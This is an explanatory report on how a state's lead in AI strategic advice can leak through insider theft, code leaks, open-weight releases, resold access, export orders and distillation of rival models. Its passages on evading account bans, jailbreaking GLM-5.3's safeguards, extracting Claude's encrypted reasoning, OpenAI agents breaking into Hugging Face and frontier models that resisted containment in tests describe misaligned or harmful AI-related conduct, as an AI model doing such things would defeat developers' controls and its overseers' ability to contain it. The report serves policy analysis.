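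Google had restricted these files to employees who needed them for their work, and Ding was one. It also monitored transfers out of its network. Even so, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google discovered the main theft at the end of December 2023, 19 months after it began. By then Ding had founded a start-up in Shanghai. One of the start-up's documents contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's platform.

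The documents were more useful to Ding than they would have been to a stranger. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that he told investors he was one of only ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. This was a sales pitch, but an engineer who has worked on such a system does know many things that its documents leave out.

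A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

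Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This is worrying, because even a feeble effort took 2,000 pages from one of the world's most technically capable companies. However, the indictment describes a start-up that had plans and investors but no working supercomputer. The case is therefore good evidence of how much an insider can take, though it does little to show that such thefts help rivals catch up.

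### What the surrounding software is worth

Claude Code is Anthropic's program for using its Claude models on software projects. It gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. In 2026 Anthropic exposed 500,000 lines of the program's source code through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, an entry in a database of AI incidents.

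Anyone who obtained the code could see how Anthropic gets its models to complete long tasks, but they didn't get Claude itself, so a competitor would have to connect the code, or ideas from it, to its own model. That can still be worth doing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such software as an algorithmic insight and note that it can improve a model's results without retraining, cheaply enough for a small team working with a public model. It is hard to know how much Anthropic's competitors gained, because a company that borrowed from the code has little reason to announce it. Code written for one model's behavior may also work poorly with another.

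The leak also exposed some of Anthropic's internal plans, and a government might lose more from that kind of exposure than from the loss of its technology. The software in an advisory system would contain the standing instructions that officials had written for the model, perhaps including which risks the leadership will accept and which outcomes it most wants to avoid. It would also show which databases the system searches. A rival could learn a good deal from this small part of the software even if its own model was too weak to use the rest.

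### Secret data, records and people

The leader's classified reports would improve a rival's advice less than one might expect, because many of them are about the rival, which already knows its own plans. Those reports would be valuable to the rival's spy-catchers, who could use them to work out which secrets have leaked and who might have leaked them. Training a model on such reports creates another way for them to leak, because models can memorise and repeat passages from their training data. A government that does this has to guard the model's weights as closely as the reports.

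A live feed is different because stealing it once isn't enough. Reports copied today may be misleading by next week. To keep up, a spy needs lasting access, and each extra day of access gives the leading state another chance to notice.

The record of past advice may be the most underrated part of the system to copy. Each entry holds a question, the system's answer, what leaders did and what happened. A rival could train its own model on the answers, using the outcomes to help choose which to imitate. It would also learn how often leaders overrule the system, and on what subjects. A new system has no such record, so this part of a lead grows with use. A rival with an equally good model would still need years to build its own record.

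Officials learn which questions get useful answers, when the model is overconfident and what it tends to overlook. A rival can recruit someone who knows these things or get them to talk, and the six vectors that RAND added for insights apply here with little change. This knowledge is most useful if the rival runs the same model. Computers are the only part a spy can't copy, and without enough of them a rival with a perfect copy of the weights can serve only a few users.

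### Stealing the advice itself

A spy may steal the system's advice rather than the system itself. Advice for a head of government is short and several people have to read it, so someone can photograph it, remember it or repeat it in conversation, just as they could with a compact algorithmic insight.

Suppose two states are negotiating over fishing rights, and the leader's AI recommends asking for 70% of the catch and accepting anything above 40%. If the rival's negotiators have read this advice, they can refuse to give the leader more than 41% and wait. The leader still has an advisory lead by definition, because neither side's AI has changed, but the lead is almost useless in this negotiation.

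This kind of theft is useful only if it continues, because each document answers one question, the answer usually stays useful for a few weeks, and the spy can't ask a follow-up. A stolen document also shows the rival what the leader is likely to do but not how best to respond, though the rival could work out much of that with a moderately good system of its own. The leader can also plant false documents, and a rival that knows some of the advice may be false has to discount all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include deliberate misinformation among the measures at ISL4, as a way of tracing leaks.

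### Using a stolen copy to predict its owner

A rival with the leader's weights could also give the copied model the leader's problems and see what it recommends. This is useful even if the advice is bad, as long as the leader is getting the same advice.

How often the two would agree depends on what the copy is missing. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the leader's secret information or instructions change the recommendation. Let *r* be the chance that the model recommends the same thing twice when given the same material, which is usually below 100% because models choose their words partly at random. Let *c* be the chance that the copy gets the recommendation right by luck when it lacks something decisive. Then

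share of recommendations predicted = (1 − *p*) × *r* + *p* × *c*

With invented values of 90% for *r* and 30% for *c*, the copy predicts 78% of recommendations if secret material matters in a fifth of cases, and 48% if it matters in 70% of cases. If leaders follow the advice 70% of the time, the rival foresees both the advice and the action in about 55% of cases in the first example and 34% in the second. The method should work best in a public crisis, where both sides see much the same facts, and worst where the leader has a well-placed spy.

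A patient rival can improve on this by running the copy hundreds of times with different guesses about what the leader knows. If the recommendation is the same under nearly all of them, the missing information probably doesn't matter. The rival can also test the copy on past crises, where the leader's actions are known. Finally, it can search for signals that push the model towards caution or concession, then send those signals. This last use is the most worrying, because the rival gains if its signals shift the advice slightly in its favour each time, even if it can't predict any single decision correctly.

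The leader can make the copy's predictions less reliable by changing models, consulting two different ones, or training its own further on material the rival lacks. It should also assume that a rival may try to make such predictions without stealing anything. If the government uses a model that anyone can buy, the rival can put the same questions to that model.

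## Open-weight releases and commercial access

A rival state can download a published model in hours or open a paid account to use a closed one in minutes. Almost all of the delay comes from waiting for a company to publish the model or sell access to it.

### What a state gets from a download

A government that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, which keeps its officials' questions private, and can train it further on its own diplomatic cables and intelligence reports. UK AISI counts this privacy and control among the benefits of open weights, but they also mean that the developer can't monitor users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model once it is released.

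Setting up the software is fairly easy. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* download page lists a few commands that start the model as a local service, which accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. A ministry that had built its software around an OpenAI model could probably switch to a downloaded model without much rewriting.

Licences are unlikely to stop a government either. GLM-5.3's licence permits local use, retraining and commercial use, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to sell the model to others as a service. A foreign ministry running the model for its own staff would not need a review, and Z.ai would have trouble enforcing the licence against a state anyway.

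The main drawback is that somebody else trained the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary testing may miss. This is a serious problem for strategic advice because a model could be excellent on most subjects but slanted on the few its makers care about, such as Taiwan. Further training might not remove the slant.

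### Who publishes strong models, and why

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 shared first place among open models on the Artificial Analysis index. Other well-known examples are DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Open models recap*, a podcast with fellow open-model specialist Florian Brand, Lambert counted seven or eight Chinese laboratories that publish their models. The main new American entrant was Thinking Machines, whose first model, Inkling, has a trillion parameters and, in Lambert's view, scores decently but below the frontier.

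A Chinese open release changes little for the Chinese government, which can probably get the model from the developer before publication. Other governments gain much more. A country without a strong AI laboratory can go from having no good model of its own to being a few months behind the United States. If China ever took the lead and its developers kept releasing their models openly, American officials could catch up the same way.

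Giving away an expensive product can make business sense. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide use of a model helps its developer improve it, and the improvements attract more users. Lambert thinks Alibaba's small open models attract developers who may later buy its cloud computing services. Companies also respond to competitors. Epoch AI notes that Baidu, a Chinese search company, cited DeepSeek's success as one reason for giving up its commitment to closed models.

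The Chinese state also encourages openness. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investment funds and subsidised computing help the leading developers bear heavy losses. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese models abroad gives Beijing leverage even if it takes no action. Beijing can't switch off a model that another state has already downloaded, so its leverage over that state mostly concerns the next model.

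### Arguments about open release

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended open release in a 2024 essay, writing that open models protect users' privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve through outsiders' work. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that people can use the same models to stop attacks as well as start them, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

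Critics reply that attackers adapt faster than defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI told TechCrunch that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI set it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers couldn't finish the hacking test. Closed models fail too, but their developers can repair them. The House committee estimates that removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

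This dispute is mostly about hacking and biological weapons. It applies poorly to strategic advice, because a request to predict an opponent's next offer looks like ordinary business or diplomatic work. Safeguards strict enough to keep a foreign ministry from using a model would make it useless to many legitimate customers. A state that wants to protect its lead in strategic advice therefore has to worry about the release itself, even if the developer's safeguards work perfectly.

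### How the supply could dry up

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. The company said the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and needed more safety work first. It published the weights on 28 August, after its announced release date, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The delay may have done little for safety. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download the model and repeat such tests.

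A two-week wait is short compared with a gap of several months, but such waits are new. Lambert recalls that Chinese developers used to publish weights within about a week of finishing a model. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing it. Lambert thought the model's size might delay serious outside use by another month. Brand was more optimistic because developers now give hosting companies the weights in advance.

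Some companies have turned towards closed models. In April 2026, Epoch AI pointed to signs of this at Alibaba and to reports that Meta would keep its next generation of models closed. Meta then said it would "eventually" offer open versions, and by July Alibaba had announced that its next big Qwen model would be open. Because these policies can change within months, any one company's current policy is a poor basis for forecasts.

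Governments could also limit foreign access to models. In the summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about doing so for the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Chinese legal experts had earlier proposed a tiered system, with a simple filing for basic models, security reviews for stronger ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive. Later in July, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to openness in AI. In November, the House committee still said only that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access.

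If developers stopped publishing open models, states that rely on them would keep the models they already had but fall steadily further behind unless they found another source.

### Chinese models in American companies

The House committee's report, published on 20 November 2026, mainly covered the use of Chinese models in the United States. The chairs of the two committees, both Republicans, had investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each.

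Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models, and the same must be true for governments. An intelligence agency trying to learn whether a rival's foreign ministry used Kimi K3 would have no customer list to obtain.

DoorDash also estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. A government that had connected a model to its databases and trained it on its own records could face a similar delay. It would have the next model's weights within a day of release but might still be using the old model to advise its leaders six months later.

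The committees' 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an American programme to develop open-weight models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The second proposal could reduce American dependence on China, but it would make an American advisory lead harder to preserve, because an American open model good enough to replace the Chinese ones would be available to every rival on the day of its release.

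### Buying access to a closed model

A foreign official can use a closed model from the day it goes on sale, but only if the developer accepts the account. OpenAI has blocked API traffic from China since July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it doesn't sell, including China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore lost access under this rule, even though Anthropic sells in Singapore. Anthropic's reason was that authorities in such places can force companies to hand over data and cooperate with intelligence services.

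Some Chinese companies choose not to use American AI tools. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code starting 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

Resellers get around the bans by opening accounts in a permitted country, using local telephone numbers and payment cards, and connecting them all to one server. The customer's software sends queries to that server, which passes them on through one of the accounts and returns the answers. If the developer closes that account, the reseller switches to another. In February 2026 Anthropic described a network of this kind with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The House committee also wrote that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers for training.

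These measures stop commercial products better than they stop small-scale government use. A company that wants to build a product on Claude needs reliable, high-volume access, and sudden account closures can ruin its business. A foreign minister's staff may need only a few hundred answers during a crisis, about as many as an ordinary business customer, so developers have little chance of noticing them.

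### The American order of June 2026

For years the United States controlled exports of AI chips but not foreign access to the models. That changed on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned that foreign military intelligence services might use them. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Anthropic understood the immediate concern to be a way of bypassing a safeguard against finding software flaws.

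The order was meant to deny the models to foreign governments, but it also covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Two weeks later the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to impose the controls again, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

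Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. This is probably right about a ban on a single company. But the government got concessions from Anthropic before it gave way, so the reversal is weak evidence that a wider ban would fail. In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A rule that covered every leading American developer and required proof of identity from each user would be much harder to evade. It would also drive away many of the developers' foreign customers and inconvenience Americans.

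### What the questions give away

A state that buys access to a foreign company's AI exposes its thinking to that company. Suppose a ministry asks in one week about insurance for ships in a certain strait, a neighbour's fuel reserves and the law of blockades. Each question is harmless by itself, but together they suggest a plan. The company may also know when each question was sent and from where. Even if the company isn't hostile, its own government may be able to demand the records.

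| Means of access | Quality of the model | Who else can read the questions | Who can end the access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Download | Usually months behind the best | Nobody, if the state's own computers are secure | Nobody |
| Direct subscription | The best on sale | The developer, and perhaps its government | The developer or its government |
| Resold access | The best on sale, if the reseller is honest | The reseller, the developer and perhaps their governments | The reseller, the developer or their governments |

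A reseller hides the customer's name from the developer but sees all the customer's questions. It may also send the questions to a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and the customer will find this hard to detect.

A ministry can disguise a question by changing the names of countries, leaving out details or sending many false questions along with the real one, but each method has drawbacks. If the strait in the example is replaced with an imaginary one, the model can no longer use information about the real one. Sending false questions preserves the detail, but someone has to make them convincing, and a recurring subject will still stand out.

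Officials will therefore be most reluctant to use a foreign service on the questions where good advice would matter most. They can still use it for training exercises, historical analysis and background on third countries. They could also ask the service's closed model a general question, such as how governments have ended similar disputes, and give its answer to an open model that has the secret details. This would transfer some of the closed model's ability with much less risk of exposing those details. How much it would transfer depends on how much of the closed model's skill lies in general knowledge and how much in reasoning about the particular case, which nobody has measured well for strategic advice.

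### When developers keep their best models back

Developers sometimes restrict a model or don't release it at all. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model could build complete attacks on software by itself. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The restricted release gave defenders a useful head start, but GLM-5.3 ended it within five months.

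A head start in AI hacking doesn't imply an equal head start in AI advice. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the general public. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which differs mainly in lacking some safeguards. Those safeguards restrict risky work such as hacking and would rarely affect an official who wants help with a negotiation. So the general ability behind Mythos was on sale about two months after Mythos Preview was announced, while its full hacking ability remained restricted.

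The gap between internal and public models may now be larger. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff wanted to keep future models internal, but Anthropic replied that limiting a model to internal use wouldn't make it safe.

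Withholding a model lengthens a state's lead only if the state itself can use it. For example, an American developer might finish a model in January, and its government might start using it in February. If the developer starts selling the model in April, a rival can buy access, and the government's lead is two months. If the developer never sells it and the rival has nothing as good until October, the lead is eight months. But if the developer also refuses to supply its own government, the model gives that government no lead, and a rival that gets an equal model in October may move ahead.

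American officials can't take access to American models for granted. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for developers to offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Yet the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The designation barred contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their work for the military. A government can thus keep part of its own staff from using the world's best model even when that model is within its borders.

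Leaders also have good reason to distrust strategic advice from models like those in the Axios report, which their own developers struggle to control. A rival with a weaker but more dependable system might get better advice.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Unauthorised users can also gain access to restricted models. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

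The group needed no great skill to gain access to Mythos. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and it still had access two weeks after the announcement.

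David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, wasn't surprised. About 40 companies had received the model, and he thought thousands of their employees could probably use it. He concluded that if an online forum could get in, China already had. There is no public evidence for this guess, but the case shows that a state shouldn't count on even one day of exclusive use when so many people have access.

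The group could only use the model, which is worth less to a government than having the weights. A spy with such access could ask a few important questions, but a ministry that sent thousands a day through a contractor's account would soon attract attention, and everything it asked might remain in Anthropic's records. Anthropic could also close the account.

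## Distillation of a leading model's answers into a rival model

A rival that can query the leader's model can train its own model on the answers. If the American accusations are right, Chinese companies have done this on an enormous scale.

### From questions to a trained model

A company distilling a rival's model first needs good questions, ideally ones that real users ask. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi took theirs from their own customers' conversations, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and sent most of its requests to Claude just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial partly to collect such conversations.

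The company then sends the questions to the stronger model, the "teacher", and saves its answers. It also wants the teacher's reasoning, because the steps are more useful for training than the conclusion alone. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to every request.

Next the company throws out bad answers, so the ones it keeps are better than the teacher's ordinary work. This is easy in mathematics, where a program can compare each solution with the known result. Suppose the teacher has a 60% chance of solving each problem on any one try, and the tries are independent. If the company asks each question four times and keeps only correct solutions, it will have at least one for about 97% of the problems.

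The company trains its own existing model, the "student", further on these answers, a step called fine-tuning. The last stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The student attempts many problems, the attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The teacher can also do the scoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers in this way.

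### Training on words and training on probabilities

Distillation used to mean something narrower. As Lambert explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the term comes from work by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015, in which the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Call the teacher's probabilities *p* and the student's *q*. The student's training then reduces

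loss = α × τ² × Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ) + (1 − α) × (−log *q*correct)

The sum runs over all possible tokens and is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. The second term rewards the student for giving the correct token a high probability, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities in the first term, so that the student also learns from tokens to which the teacher gave a low probability.

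A company that has only the teacher's text can't calculate the first term. It reduces this instead:

loss = −Σ log *q*(next token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the answer so far)

Suppose that at some point in a forecast the teacher model gives "likely" a probability of 60%, "possible" 30% and "unlikely" 10%. A student model trained on the probabilities learns all three numbers at once, whereas a saved answer contains only one of the words. From 100 answers to the same question, the student could estimate the 60% to within about five points, so text can replace the probabilities, but only in large amounts.

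In Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models, a small model fine-tuned on a teacher's finished answers scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition. It scored 74.4% when it generated its own attempts and learned from the teacher's probabilities at each step, which took about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning would have needed. Customers of a closed model rarely get the full probabilities, so in practice this method requires the weights. A rival that downloaded or stole the weights could distil more efficiently than a customer could.

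### What distillation saves

The clearest public measurements of distillation come from R1, which DeepSeek distilled into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Epoch AI collected the scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in natural science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
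| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but scored little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from random guessing. This is probably because GPQA requires wide knowledge, which a small model has little room to store. A state that wanted a good adviser would use a large student, so this limit matters less for states than for companies that want cheap models.

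R1 can be distilled in this way with only about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, these amounts would cost $100,000 and $2.5 million, which any government could afford.

The saving in computing power is harder to estimate. On GPQA, the Qwen students needed several times less computing than ordinary training would have taken to reach the same score, and on MATH the saving was far larger. Epoch AI distrusts such results because they vary so much between tests. From broader evidence, it guesses that distillation cuts the computing a developer needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. This estimate is rough. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model trained on a sixth as many tokens as comparable models, but distillation was only one of several reasons for that. If the factor were four, a leader with ten times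 a rival's computing power would still have an effective advantage of two and a half to one.

### The American accusations

Anthropic published its first accusations on 23 February 2026. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers:

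| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
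| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure |

Many of these exchanges were probably not training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its model-training software. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

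Some of those customers worked for governments. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu for analysis. A request that DeepSeek forwarded contained working passwords for a Russian government database. These users had chosen a Chinese model, but an American company ended up with their secrets. Even officials who trust a model's country of origin can't be sure their questions stay there.

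Anthropic competes with all seven companies and wants tighter controls on China, and outsiders can't check its records, but its accusations are fairly specific. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched MiniMax's requests to the company's published product plans. OpenAI has made similar complaints. According to Just Security, it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. At the end of September, it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

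The US government went further in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI in September 2026. The agencies named six companies and alleged that distillation is the "critical core" of their model development, and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

Release dates cast doubt on the details. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the agencies list 12 American models as sources for the two. At least eight of them came out after R1. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash that spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. MiniMax supposedly used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November.

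One innocent explanation is that the agencies may have grouped later versions under the original names, since DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025 and MiniMax updated M2 that December. Even so, the lists are better evidence of which models a company queried than of which answers went into which product. They can't support the claim that the original R1 was largely a copy of models like GPT-5.

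### Five weeks from Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3

The agencies also allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, distillation can be very fast. According to *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026), Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Moonshot could have queried Fable 5 on only about 19 of those days, because the American export order kept it switched off for much of June.

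The nineteen days that Fable 5 was available would have been enough to gather the answers. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges totalled 100 billion tokens, or almost 8,000 per exchange. Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude from May to July. If a tenth of those had gone to Fable 5 and been as long as MiniMax's, Moonshot would have collected nearly 4 billion tokens, about as many as it took to distil R1. Companies can also start collecting answers from a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

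But the evidence that Moonshot did this is mixed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already made the accusation in July. Kimi K3 has called itself Claude about 15% of the time, ignacyr notes, which suggests that it trained on some Claude answers, though not necessarily from Fable 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president didn't endorse the charge. Anthropic should know best, and its September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or its stronger sister models, and the only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu.

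Even if the claim is true, five weeks was only enough time to improve a nearly finished model. Moonshot could not have trained so large a model from scratch in that time, so it could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of training. The resulting model also fell short of Fable 5, since scaling01 still expected Chinese developers to need most of a year to match Mythos Preview, a model of Fable 5's class. A reasonable guess is that a company with a strong model and a working system for collecting answers can gain part of a new model's ability within one or two months after it goes on sale. Matching the whole model takes longer, and distillation alone may never achieve it.

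### Replies and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the Chinese state-owned *Global Times*, reports that the ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. None of the three accused companies had answered publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February.

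The ministry is right that Americans also distil. Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out. This was legal because Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. If China took the lead with open models, American developers could distil them without fake accounts.

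Lambert doubts that distillation explains much of China's progress. He argues that it helps with fine-tuning, but that the strongest abilities now come from reinforcement learning. A large reinforcement learning run needs tens of millions of attempts, and using a model like Fable 5 to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. A better teacher model also doesn't reliably produce a better student model. One of the best public collections of reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model, and researchers who tried stronger teachers have struggled to improve on it. Lambert thinks a Chinese laboratory might gain a few months in one field by distilling an American model that is unusually good at it.

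He makes another good argument in his podcast with Brand. If distillation were enough, any developer could catch up with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 by training on their answers, and nobody has. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that a strong model's answers are an efficient way to start a new model reasoning, but not the main driver of Chinese progress. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending the practice would cause a temporary setback, worst for independent labs that lack a large technology company's data.

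ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model without distilling any other company's model, and it scored 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition. A developer can therefore build a strong reasoning model without distilling a rival's. But Microsoft is one of the richest companies in the world, so its success is little evidence of what a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' computing could do.

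Distillation probably shortens the gap by some months, and it helps most just after American developers make an advance that others can buy. The agencies' phrase "critical core" overstates its role. But Lambert may underrate how useful a few months are to a government, because in a crisis those months could be most of the leader's lead in AI advice.

### Defences and their costs

A model's developer can hide its reasoning. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning and an encrypted copy of the full version, which their software can send back with the next request. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude reveal the encrypted text in a later session. Anthropic responded with a check, described in its *Preserved thinking*, that returns an error if a customer has changed any part of the conversation before the encrypted reasoning. Some honest customers had to rewrite their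 software because it also edited earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation.

Anthropic also looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, blocks requests that resemble a distillation campaign and asks customers it suspects to prove their identity. When it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second set of accounts. In October Anthropic reported that its defences had cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

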